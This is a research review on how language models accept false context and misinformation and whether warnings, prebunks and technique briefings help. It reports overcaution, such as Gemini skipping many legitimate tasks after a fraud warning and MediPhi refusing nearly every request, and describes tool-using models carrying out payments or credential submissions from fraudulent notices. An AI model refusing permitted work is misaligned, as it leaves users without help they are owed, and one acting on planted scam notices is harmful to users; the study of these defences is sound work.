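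GPT-5.5 did much better here than GPT-5.2 did with plausible passages. GPT-5.5 is newer, but its task was also easier because it had to disregard one sentence about a film or a book instead of a realistic passage. Its instructions included both a warning about errors and an order to ignore the document, so the result does not separate their effects.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Switching between such wordings changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A single acceptance rate therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model.

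### Sources and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked which source a model follows when two disagree. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not use memory to decide. The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

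source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives each of two dates of birth a probability of 50%. If the first date's probability rises to 70% when the first is attributed to a civil registry and the second to a social media user, the registry's advantage is 0.20. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

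Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Someone planting a falsehood might therefore only need to repeat it, rather than find better sources. Agreement between many documents can also override a model's memory. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues found that models given 50 to 100 retrieved passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

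The invented facts gave the models no good reason to choose either answer, but many chose one anyway. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59%, while the three OLMo-2 models gave it about 1% or less. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer contradicted the preference the model had shown when using the sources. Kanaan and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in models that followed notices the models themselves had rated as untrustworthy.

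### Attention heads

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that favour memory or context. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. If a document says that Poland's capital is London, one head may bring "London" forward from the document while another supports "Warsaw", which the model learned in training. Yu and colleagues identified heads of both kinds in 2023. Jin and colleagues then proposed resolving conflicts between memory and context by removing or altering the heads that cause them.

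Adjusting a single head is unreliable because its role can change. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which "memory heads" and "context heads" swapped roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. An adjustment that makes the model favor its memory on one prompt could therefore make it favor the document on another. The effect of adjusting several heads together is also not simply the sum of their separate effects.

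Other components also affect the choice. Jeripity Venkata cites evidence that feed-forward modules, which process each position separately, can overwrite information from the context with learned facts. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated which of the two answers each layer of their models favoured. The answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, after many components had contributed.

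Even a reliable "memory" switch would only change a model's response bias, because the model would ignore correct documents too.

### Training to follow instructions

To turn a language model into a chat assistant, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training makes a model more likely to accept a user's false claims. The study used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer when given a paragraph arguing for it. One paragraph argued that Virginia, not Delaware, was the first US state.

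The effect depended on who appeared to supply the paragraph. On one set of questions, the original Llama-3-8B accepted the false answer 52% of the time when the paragraph came from the user and 66% when it appeared as the assistant's own message. In the instruction-trained version, the rate rose to 77% for the user's messages and fell to 47% for the assistant's. Of the other three open models, all but Qwen2.5-7B also became most susceptible to the user's messages.

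These figures probably overstate gullibility, because the instructions told the models to answer "based on the document" and did not let them decline. A model trained to follow instructions should follow that one more closely, which may explain some of the increase. The direction of the change also varies between models. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the instruction-trained versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised answer 21 points more often than the originals, while further training made Qwen3 models give it 13 points less often.

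### How often models accept false claims

In the largest medical test, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models (*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, *The Lancet Digital Health*). *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the design. The false claims came from hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation, 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums, and fictional cases written for the test. The models accepted nearly a third of the false claims, even though the basic prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated information.

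Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. One of the study's senior researchers told Mount Sinai that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison does not establish this, because the two sources differed in their claims as well as their style. During training, models had probably read corrections of the popular health myths found on Reddit, but not of a recommendation that two doctors had just invented for a discharge note. The invented recommendation also appeared in an otherwise genuine note.

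Omar and colleagues better isolated the effect of wording by presenting the same claim with different justifications. Attributing it to an experienced senior clinician increased acceptance, but saying that many people supported it reduced acceptance by almost 20 points, perhaps because models associate that argument with misinformation. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

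The best-performing model, GPT-4o, accepted 10.6% of the false claims. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused almost every request. The test measured only how often models accepted false claims, so the other models' rates could also reflect a general tendency to accept or reject claims rather than an ability to tell true ones from false ones.

Models do worse when a user takes a falsehood for granted. For *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected misinformed questions from real chats and social media and had GPT-4 write more in the same style. One question was how far from a 5G tower people should live to avoid radiation, which assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, accepted and reinforced the false premise in 25.8% of its replies, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for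 Llama-3.1-70B. All the models did much better when the user asked outright whether the claim was true.

The difference shows that knowing a fact is not enough to make a model reject a false premise. Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.8% on multiple-choice questions about whether such claims were true, but went along with most of the false premises. *When Helpfulness Backfires* likewise found that models complied with medical requests based on errors they knew enough to identify. Models did even worse when they lacked the knowledge. For false claims that first circulated in 2025, after most of the models had finished training, most models reinforced the premise in more than 70% of replies, and few suggested checking the claim instead.

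How strongly a query assumes a false claim also affects accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) used five levels, from a neutral query to one that strongly presupposes the claim. On false claims, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 74.7% at the first level to 36.5% at the last. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.2%. Reasoning helped most when the query was most misleading, but it did not eliminate the drop.

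*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) also included questions with sound premises. A small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The study attributes the made-up answers to a failure to recognise when a question should not be answered. If answering counts as accepting the premise, however, these rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −1.5, which suggests that the model could tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent but was strongly inclined to answer. These estimates are rough because the 0.7% refusal rate comes from a single question.

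Newer models still accept some false evidence. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models made recommendations after a simulated social network had spread false claims about something that does not exist. Claude Opus 5 recommended it 15.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 35.5% and Qwen3-32B 75.8%. Letting them search again lowered these rates by only two to five percentage points. The models could not have stored facts about something invented, so the test measures how readily they rely on thin evidence more than whether they keep to stored facts when the context contradicts them.

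### Which assumptions of inoculation theory apply to models

Inoculation theory assumes that people already hold a belief that they can defend. A model's counterpart is its parametric memory, where well-learned facts are usually harder to override. But in the work that Augenstein describes, facts that never change were the easiest to override. These facts may resemble McGuire's truisms, which people never practise defending. Perhaps training texts seldom challenge or defend such facts, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

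The theory also requires counterarguments. A model has often read them in training, since it can label many false claims correctly when asked. But it may not use that knowledge when a question takes the claim for granted. McGuire thought that people, too, fail to use or develop arguments for a truism until something makes them see the need. Asking a model directly about the claim, or telling it to rely on its own knowledge, can have a similar effect.

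Inoculating a model probably does not involve anything like felt threat. Psychologists ask people whether they feel threatened or motivated, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence because its stated trust in sources can contradict its behaviour. Instruction training gives models lasting tendencies that may look like motivation, such as relying more on what a user says. But a warning in the prompt does not necessarily change these tendencies the way a threat is supposed to motivate a person.

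HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports a proposal by Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, who wrote a commentary on the study by Omar and colleagues. They suggest inoculation prompting, which means training a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation, so that it learns to associate such claims with the instruction and is more truthful when the instruction is absent. This method does not rely on threat or on rehearsing counterarguments, so a model might benefit without feeling threatened.

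People gradually forget an inoculation, whereas a model's parameters stay the same between conversations unless developers retrain it. A lesson in the prompt stays available word for word until it is removed from the context. But Augenstein reports that models use long contexts less faithfully, and in tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, a paragraph of unrelated text changed how much influence an earlier sentence had. In a long conversation, a lesson could therefore lose its effect because of the text that follows it, even if no time has passed.

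## Warnings and refuted examples placed in the prompt

The most direct way to inoculate a language model is to put the inoculation in its prompt, ahead of the false context. Kanaan and colleagues tried this with a forewarning alone and with prebunks that combined a warning with a refuted example. They recorded how credible the models found false notices and whether the models then acted on them.

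### False notices and simulated tools

The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write notices in which fictional organisations told the reader to do something. Of the 196 false notices in the test, 79 asked for payments or credentials, much like ordinary scams. The other 117 gave wrong information about schedules, places or procedures. In one scam-like case, a bank has supposedly locked the user's account, and the user asks the model to submit an unlocking form with an account number and a one-time code.

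Each false notice was paired with a legitimate one from the same organisation, containing a request that a useful assistant should carry out. The legitimate notice was a different, harmless message rather than a true version of the same claim. In one pair from the same batch, which the researchers kept for another experiment, the false notice told students to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. or lose it, while the legitimate one invited them to register for a volunteer fair. A model that simply avoided risky actions would do well on such pairs without knowing which notice was true.

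In each trial, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked for the action in the same conversation, and the model could call simulated tools to submit forms, send payments, message people or add calendar events. An action counted as harmful only if the tool call was complete and included the damaging content, such as the one-time code.

Before some trials, the researchers gave the model an extra message. The 44-word forewarning described messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees as "a common vector for fraud". It also said that the model might see one and should verify such claims through an official channel before acting. The two prebunks were each about 200 words long and contained a warning, a misleading example written by a model and a refutation. One example was written like a news report, and the other as an instruction to act,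 like the test notices. Because extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever its content, the researchers also used an unrelated 196-word message as a control, which matched the prebunks in length but was much longer than the forewarning.

The table gives the share of notices on which each model acted.

| Model | Harmful: no message | Harmful: unrelated message | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: report-style prebunk | Harmful: notice-style prebunk | Legitimate: no message | Legitimate: forewarning |
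|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. The reduction for Gemma-2-9B was only eight points, and half of it arose because the unrelated message had made that model take harmful actions more often.

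Neither prebunk beat the forewarning in any model. Both did significantly worse on Llama, and the report-style one did significantly worse on Gemini. The researchers kept the examples separate from the test notices, so every attack was new to the models. McGuire's students also gained nothing from refutation alone when they immediately met objections it had not covered. So although the refuted example is the core of McGuire's method, these results don't clearly show that the method fails to transfer from people to models.

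The forewarning mentioned account verification and fees, and it helped all four open-weight models more with payment and credential requests than with logistics notices. Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions fell from 34% to 6% on payment and credential requests and from 98% to 82% on logistics notices, and Llama showed a similar difference. Gemini already refused every payment and credential request, so it improved only on logistics notices, where its harmful actions fell from 48% to 12%.

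### The cost to legitimate tasks

Gemini took the fewest harmful actions after the forewarning, but it also stopped doing much of its legitimate work. On the 196 pairs, the forewarning prevented about 43 harmful actions and about 80 legitimate ones.

The forewarning made Gemini far more reluctant to act and no better at choosing when to act. The formulas for d′ and c apply to actions as well as judgements if a legitimate action counts as a hit and a harmful one as a false alarm. Without a message, z(0.89) is about 1.23 and z(0.29) about −0.55, so d′ is about 1.78 and c about −0.34. With the forewarning, z(0.48) is about −0.05 and z(0.07) about −1.48, so d′ is about 1.43 and c about +0.76.

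The calculation pools 196 different notices and assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. With this many notices, the fall in d′ could also be due to chance, but the shift in c is much too large for that. These rates therefore don't establish that the forewarning damaged Gemini's discrimination, and they provide no evidence that it helped.

Half of the notices in the test were false, which makes the forewarning look more useful than it would be in an ordinary inbox. If only one notice in 100 were false and the rates stayed the same, Gemini would leave about 185 legitimate tasks undone for every harmful action the forewarning prevented. That might be acceptable for bank transfers, but it would be hard to justify for calendar entries.

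Gemma-2-27B lost fewer legitimate actions than Llama (about 14 versus about 35) and avoided nearly as many harmful ones (about 39 versus about 43).

The wording of the forewarning may explain some of the uncompleted tasks. It told the models to verify claims through an official channel, but none of their tools could look anything up. A model that followed this literally could only decline or ask the user to check, even if the notice was legitimate. A real user might welcome being asked, but the test counted asking as a failure to complete the task. The forewarning also combined a warning with an instruction, so the experiment does not show which one changed the models' behaviour.

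The forewarning and both prebunks made all five models' credibility ratings better at separating false notices from legitimate ones, raising the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.20. Qwen3-14B still carried out nearly every harmful request, even though its ratings improved.

### Better ratings or lower ratings

A separate experiment by Kanaan and colleagues measured only credibility ratings. Three models rated 250 narratives generated by other models and 250 genuine items based on guidance from public agencies. The table covers six of the 11 conditions and gives the AUC for separating the two kinds and the change in c, where a positive number means more scepticism. The last two rows combine the same forewarning with an example from either fact-checked misinformation or the generated narratives.

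| Message | Gemma-2-27B: AUC | Change in c | Llama-3.1-8B: AUC | Change in c | GPT-OSS-20B: AUC | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | | 0.672 | | 0.726 | |
| Forewarning | 0.816 | +0.09 | 0.713 | +0.14 | 0.750 | +0.35 |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 | +0.14 | 0.671 | +0.28 | 0.710 | +0.37 |
| General advice to be sceptical | 0.789 | 0.00 | 0.672 | −0.04 | 0.821 | +1.36 |
| Fact-checked example | 0.827 | −0.02 | 0.675 | −0.28 | 0.707 | +0.04 |
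| Generated example | 0.683 | +0.12 | 0.674 | +0.31 | 0.759 | +0.38 |

Most of the messages changed response bias more than discrimination. The generated example made Llama more sceptical by 0.31, but the unrelated message had almost the same effect without mentioning deception. If the example had been compared only with no message, the whole shift would have seemed to come from the example. Studies of Bad News that had no control group have the same weakness.

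The forewarning raised the AUC in all three models, though only slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. No other message in the table raised it in all three by more than a trace. A fact-checked example gave Gemma its best result but did not help the other two models, while a generated example made Gemma's discrimination worse.

None of this directly measures how well a model detects falsehoods. The researchers asked for misleading narratives and kept those that another model judged credible and likely to spread. Two annotators checked 150 of them and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as false. So a model that found such a narrative credible was often right, and more scepticism in those cases would have been a mistake. The AUC measures how well a model separated generated stories from official guidance, perhaps partly by their style. The researchers therefore wrote new,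 deliberately false notices for the tests of action.

### Acting despite doubt

Models often acted on notices they had rated low in credibility. Without a protective message, Gemini carried out 27% of the harmful requests based on notices it had rated 3 or lower. The figure was 63% for Llama, 67% for Gemma-2-27B, 73% for Gemma-2-9B and 99% for Qwen3-14B.

Four of the models acted more often on notices they rated as more credible. But the four open-weight models acted on 93% to 99% of the logistics notices, and their ratings of these notices did not significantly predict whether they would act. Gemini gave the logistics notices an average rating of only 1.70 and still acted on 48% of them, while refusing all the scam-like ones. Its decisions seem to have depended more on whether the action looked dangerous than on whether the notice was true.

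Some of these actions are less foolish than they sound. A model cannot determine when a fictional university is closed, and the user had explicitly asked for the action. A human assistant might also voice a doubt and then do as asked. The scoring treated models that warned the user while acting the same as models that gave no warning.

Kanaan and colleagues tested how much the explicit request mattered by having the user forward the necessary details and ask the model to handle the matter as it thought best. The follow-up used the false notices along with real attacks from fact-checking archives and a collection of scam text messages. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate ones fell by a similar amount. For notices rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful action fell from 67% to 27%. The explicit request therefore caused much of the harm, which fits the earlier finding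 that training models to follow instructions can make them rely more on what users say.

Making the notices less believable had much less effect. The researchers had GPT-4o add spelling mistakes, generic greetings and other signs of a scam to 395 notices, without changing their claims or the actions they requested. The average rating fell by almost one point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. An inoculation that makes a model doubt a claim may therefore do little to stop the model from acting on it.

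Asking a model how credible a notice was reduced harmful actions about as much as warning it about fraud. When the researchers left out this rating question, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 points, with increases of 27 points for payment and credential requests and 7 for logistics notices. The forewarning lowered harmful actions by about 14 points on average relative to no message.

The main results are probably optimistic because assistants do not normally rate each message before acting on it. Without the rating question, Gemini acted on 48% of the false notices and the other four models on 91% to 99%. The main experiment did not test the forewarning without that question, so it is unclear how well the forewarning works alone.

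The rating question may also interfere with fewer genuine requests than a warning does. In tests with 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests, it reduced Llama's harmful actions from 92.2% to 77.5% and Gemma-2-9B's from 93.6% to 86.8%. Both models still completed 97.5% of the genuine requests. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.54 to 1.20 for Llama and from about 0.44 to 0.84 for Gemma, so the models became better at distinguishing attacks from genuine requests, not just more likely to refuse. Each figure comes from a single run, and two small models provide limited evidence. Still, the result resembles Pennycook and colleagues' finding that inoculation helped people judge headlines only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

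Another message repeated the model's own rating before the request. It lowered harmful actions by 16 points on average compared with no message, which was not significantly different from the forewarning's effect. The effect was largest in Gemma-2-9B, where harmful actions fell from 83% to 56%, while the forewarning lowered them only to 79%. That model's ratings apparently contained useful doubts that did not affect its actions until they were repeated next to the request.

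Models can also recognise that a statement doesn't apply to a question, yet still follow it when asked only for an answer. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models true statements about the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. In a separate request, the models judged whether each statement applied to the question. Among questions they could answer correctly without help, they still chose the answer suggested by the statement in 20.3% of cases where they had judged it inapplicable. Because the judgement and the answer came from separate requests, the models may not have noticed the mismatch while answering.

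### A hand-written example

Refuted examples did better in an earlier, smaller experiment by Kanaan and colleagues. They gave Gemma-2-27B tools and tested it on 20 false claims they had written themselves, running each claim five times under each condition. One message added a hand-written example to the forewarning. The example was a notice saying that voters must reconfirm their registration within 60 days because of a new rule, and the message labelled it as a case of procedural confusion and manufactured urgency.

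| Message | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| Forewarning | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Forewarning with hand-written example | 0.23 | 0.90 | 2.0 |

The d′ values, calculated from the rates in the table, suggest that the refuted example made Gemma-2-27B more selective. An unrelated message of almost the same length left the rate of harmful actions at 0.74, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Gemma-2-27B's result is the best for a refuted example in any of these experiments.

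This result did not carry over to other models. In Gemma-2-9B, harmful actions were about equally common with the example (0.36) and with the forewarning alone (0.38). In Llama-3.1-8B, they were more common with the example (0.32) than with the forewarning alone (0.20). Llama's legitimate actions also fell from 0.79 to 0.60 with the example and to 0.44 with the forewarning, so the safer message again prevented more legitimate actions.

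This experiment used only twenty claims, and the example resembled one of them, although none of the models acted on that claim even without a warning. The example also named two manipulation techniques, which may have helped more than the refuted claim did. The later experiment with 196 notices used only examples written by models, so it is not known whether a carefully written one would help there.

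### Warnings about documents and medical claims

Warnings have had larger effects in some tests where the model only had to answer. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a medical condition. They counted an answer as an error if the model elaborated on that detail. Across six models, a cautionary prompt lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. The error rate of the best model, GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from a model's choice of words, made no significant difference.

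Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, later repeated the test on GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. A single cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, a much larger improvement than the warning had produced in GPT-4o. Neither result shows whether the warning worsens responses to accurate cases, because every case contained an invented detail.

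Han and colleagues also found that models respond very differently to warnings. Their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, told it to rely on its own knowledge if the document "appears to contain incorrect information". On one set of factual questions, this cut acceptance of false answers by 69.1% in GPT-4o and 20.1% in GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed it in the four small open models. These numbers are given as percentage points in the main text but as relative changes in the figures and appendix. The researchers suggest that the OpenAI models follow system prompts more strictly. If so, a warning works much like any other instruction, and a model that follows instructions poorly will gain little from it.

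Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested a warning on newer models and checked for some of its downsides. They added false claims to medical exam questions and other clinical problems. The warning said that the added material might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and told the model to ignore anything that conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. The first pair of columns below shows how often one false claim made a model abandon an initially correct answer. The last pair shows accuracy when the model saw a true statement supporting the right answer and a false statement supporting each wrong answer.

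| Model | Misled by one false claim: no warning | Warning | Accuracy with nothing added: no warning | Warning | Accuracy with true and false claims: no warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 48.3% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 28.5% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 57.4% | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 54.0% |

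The warning helped all three models, but each still abandoned 28% to 58% of its correct answers after reading one false claim. The warning seems to have done only modest harm. Gemini's accuracy fell by almost four points on questions with no added claims, and the other two models changed little. With the warning, all three were more accurate when they saw the mixture of claims than when they saw none, so they were evidently still using the true statements. The test did not include questions with only a true statement added, which would have shown more directly whether the warning made models distrust good information.

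Stricter instructions can do more damage. Wang and colleagues told their six models to answer only from statements that applied to the question, to leave out their own knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if such statements were missing or in conflict. When the models were given a statement about the wrong year, place or person, the share of misled answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. Correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined to answer 77.9% of the time, as instructed. But accuracy also dropped, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the models had a correct and applicable statement and should have answered.

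Giving a model a way to check claims may help more than telling it to be careful. When Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web on a small set of very difficult questions, the share of correct answers lost to a single false claim fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.3% to 40.7% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The warning was tested on different questions, and each of these rates is based on a few dozen answers at most, so the two methods cannot be compared exactly. Kanaan and colleagues' forewarning told models to verify suspicious notices but gave them no way to do so, and nobody has yet tested that warning together with a search tool.

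## Teaching a model the techniques of misinformation

A search tool can only find a correction that somebody has already published. Fact-checkers usually reach a false claim after it has spread, and a model has no stored knowledge of events after its training. A briefing on misinformation techniques might help in these cases, because it doesn't require facts about the particular claim. It should help most when readers don't know the facts, since they then have little to go on except how the claim is presented.

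The danger is that true claims use the same techniques. Newspapers cite experts, and health agencies try to frighten people about smoking. A technique is evidence of falsehood only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones, and the difference can be small. In *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski et al., 2025), five models looked for six persuasion strategies in news articles and social media posts. They found at least one in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts. If half of all texts were disinformation, finding at least one strategy in a text would raise the probability that it was disinformation from 50% to only about 56%. Some strategies, such as attacks on a person's reputation, were stronger evidence of disinformation, but justification, which includes appeals to authority, was about as common in credible texts.

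### A playbook drawn from fact-checks

Guo, Ye and colleagues based their briefing on 214,646 claims in 51 languages that fact-checkers had examined between January 2019 and April 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim. Two researchers merged the resulting 28,000 or so labels into 48 strategies and sorted most of these into 13 groups:

- **Social influence:** authority, commitment and consistency, liking, scarcity, social proof (many people believe it) and unity (people like us believe it).
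- **Emotion:** emotional appeal, appeal to fear, vivid imagery and conspiracy theory.
- **Information:** hiding, manipulating or fabricating it.

Authority and emotional appeal each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories appeared in only 5.5%, but they were linked to fear and fabricated information in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims.

These figures cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and the fact-checkers rated just 4.3% of those claims true. The playbook therefore shows that appeals to authority are common in misinformation, but not that they are less common in true claims. Placing a claim in some of the groups also requires already knowing that it is false, since readers can rarely tell from the wording alone that a claim fabricates information.

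The researchers compared five conditions, which they call briefings, though one had no message. In the accuracy prompt, they asked whether a claim was accurate to the best of the reader's knowledge. The technique lesson described the 13 groups, how common they were and which tended to appear together. The reminder was that a persuasion strategy shows how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true. The full briefing combined the lesson with the reminder.

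The reminder given to models repeated the accuracy question, but it also told the model not to mark a claim down merely for using a strategy, and to reserve scepticism for claims that both used such strategies and were implausible. With the technique lesson, the model also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it. None of the conditions controlled for the extra text, whereas Kanaan and colleagues used an unrelated message to do so.

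### The same briefings for models and people

The main test used 280 short claims about eight subjects, such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers took the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. The main model they tested was GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, so they chose events from after that month. The model rated each claim from 1 to 7 for believability while playing 50 Americans, whose profiles came from real people's survey answers.

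The table shows the AUC and the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more recent training data, so its figures cover the 40 true claims but only the 105 false claims for which it reported no factual basis. The last two columns come from a separate experiment with people.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: gap | AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap | AUC | People: gap | AUC |
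|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 | 0.88 | 0.680 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.666 | 1.16 | 0.701 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.686 | 1.29 | 0.742 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Technique lesson only | 1.61 | 0.818 | 0.44 | 0.602 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Full briefing | 2.06 | 0.812 | 1.96 | 0.812 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The full briefing made GPT-4o-mini better at telling true claims from false ones, not just more suspicious. Its average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, while its average rating of false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63. Converting the AUC to d′ gives an increase from about 0.67 to 1.25. The technique lesson alone produced practically the same AUC, so adding the reminder moved the ratings of true and false claims further apart without improving how the model ranked the claims. A developer who could freely choose the cut-off for accepting a claim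 would have gained nothing from adding the reminder for this model.

Gemini needed the reminder to benefit from the lesson. The lesson alone lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but left false ones at 4.38. This is worse than a general rise in suspicion, which would have lowered both. The lesson presents authority as one of the most common strategies in misinformation, and some of the true claims cite authorities such as the FBI, so Gemini may have rated those claims lower. The researchers did not test this explanation. People in Pennycook and colleagues' study also needed an added prompt to benefit.

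GPT-4o-mini showed the expected advantage for unfamiliar material, but it was small. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.38 points on the 108 false claims where the model reported no reliable factual basis, and by 1.19 points on another 122 where it reported some relevant general knowledge. Such knowledge can be enough to reject, for example, a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips.

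### A weaker effect in people

In the human experiment, 749 American adults each received one of the five briefings and rated 20 of the claims. Those given the technique lesson also practised spotting the strategies in three examples, with feedback. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.58, so the study did not establish an average benefit. The difference in AUC was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after adding back three fraudulent responses that the researchers had excluded.

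The full briefing seemed to help with claims about unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected those ratings. Participants who had to study the techniques were also more likely to drop out (15% compared with 8%), so those who finished may have been more motivated.

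None of the briefings made people noticeably more suspicious of true claims, which every group rated between 5.08 and 5.09 on average. The full briefing made people three times as likely to mention a taught strategy when explaining their rating of a false claim, but they still did so in only 4.1% of explanations.

People had less room to improve than GPT-4o-mini, because even without a briefing their gap was about as wide as the model's after the full briefing. They could also have followed these events in the news, while the model's training ended before the events happened.

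### How much the playbook results prove

The choice of claims probably made the briefing look more effective than it would be elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims, guided by the same strategies that the briefing taught. The true claims came from published sources, and many were plain statements, such as the FBI's estimate that violent crime fell by 4.5% in 2024. A model could therefore tell many true claims from false ones by their style. The test also included little writing that was emotional but accurate, which a lesson on misinformation techniques might make a reader distrust. Misinformation written by people might also be harder to recognise.

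The 50 simulated Americans were one model answering under different profiles, so they were not 50 independent tests either, and the narrow confidence intervals do not indicate how the briefing would work with other events or models. Both models are also small and have since been superseded. The study measured only believability ratings, which may not predict actions, as the tests by Kanaan and colleagues showed.

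Guo and colleagues also tested whether the playbook could help an attacker. It made GPT-4o's false claims somewhat more believable to simulated readers, though still less believable than fact-checked claims about the same events. Giving those readers the full briefing lowered their ratings by more than the playbook had raised them. But this test used no true claims, so general suspicion could also explain the drop. To limit misuse, the researchers share the technique lesson only on request, which makes the study harder to repeat.

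### Analysing persuasion and malicious intent

Two related studies had models analyse a text before judging it. In *PCoT*, a model first looked for the six persuasion strategies and explained its findings, then decided whether the text was disinformation. The researchers scored the decisions with F1, which combines the share of disinformation that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The average F1 rose from 0.711 to 0.815. A simpler version that gave the models only a general definition of persuasion averaged 0.791, so most of the improvement came without teaching any particular technique.

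F1 can also rise just because a model flags more texts, including credible ones. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 disinformation texts and 10 of 100 credible ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If it then flags 80 and 24, its F1 rises to 0.78, but d′ stays at about 1.5.

In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the purpose of a text. Working with fact-checkers, they compiled MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles, and labelled 584 of them as disinformation. They also marked whether each of the 584 aimed to undermine public institutions, change political views, weaken international alliances, promote social antagonism or spread anti-scientific views.

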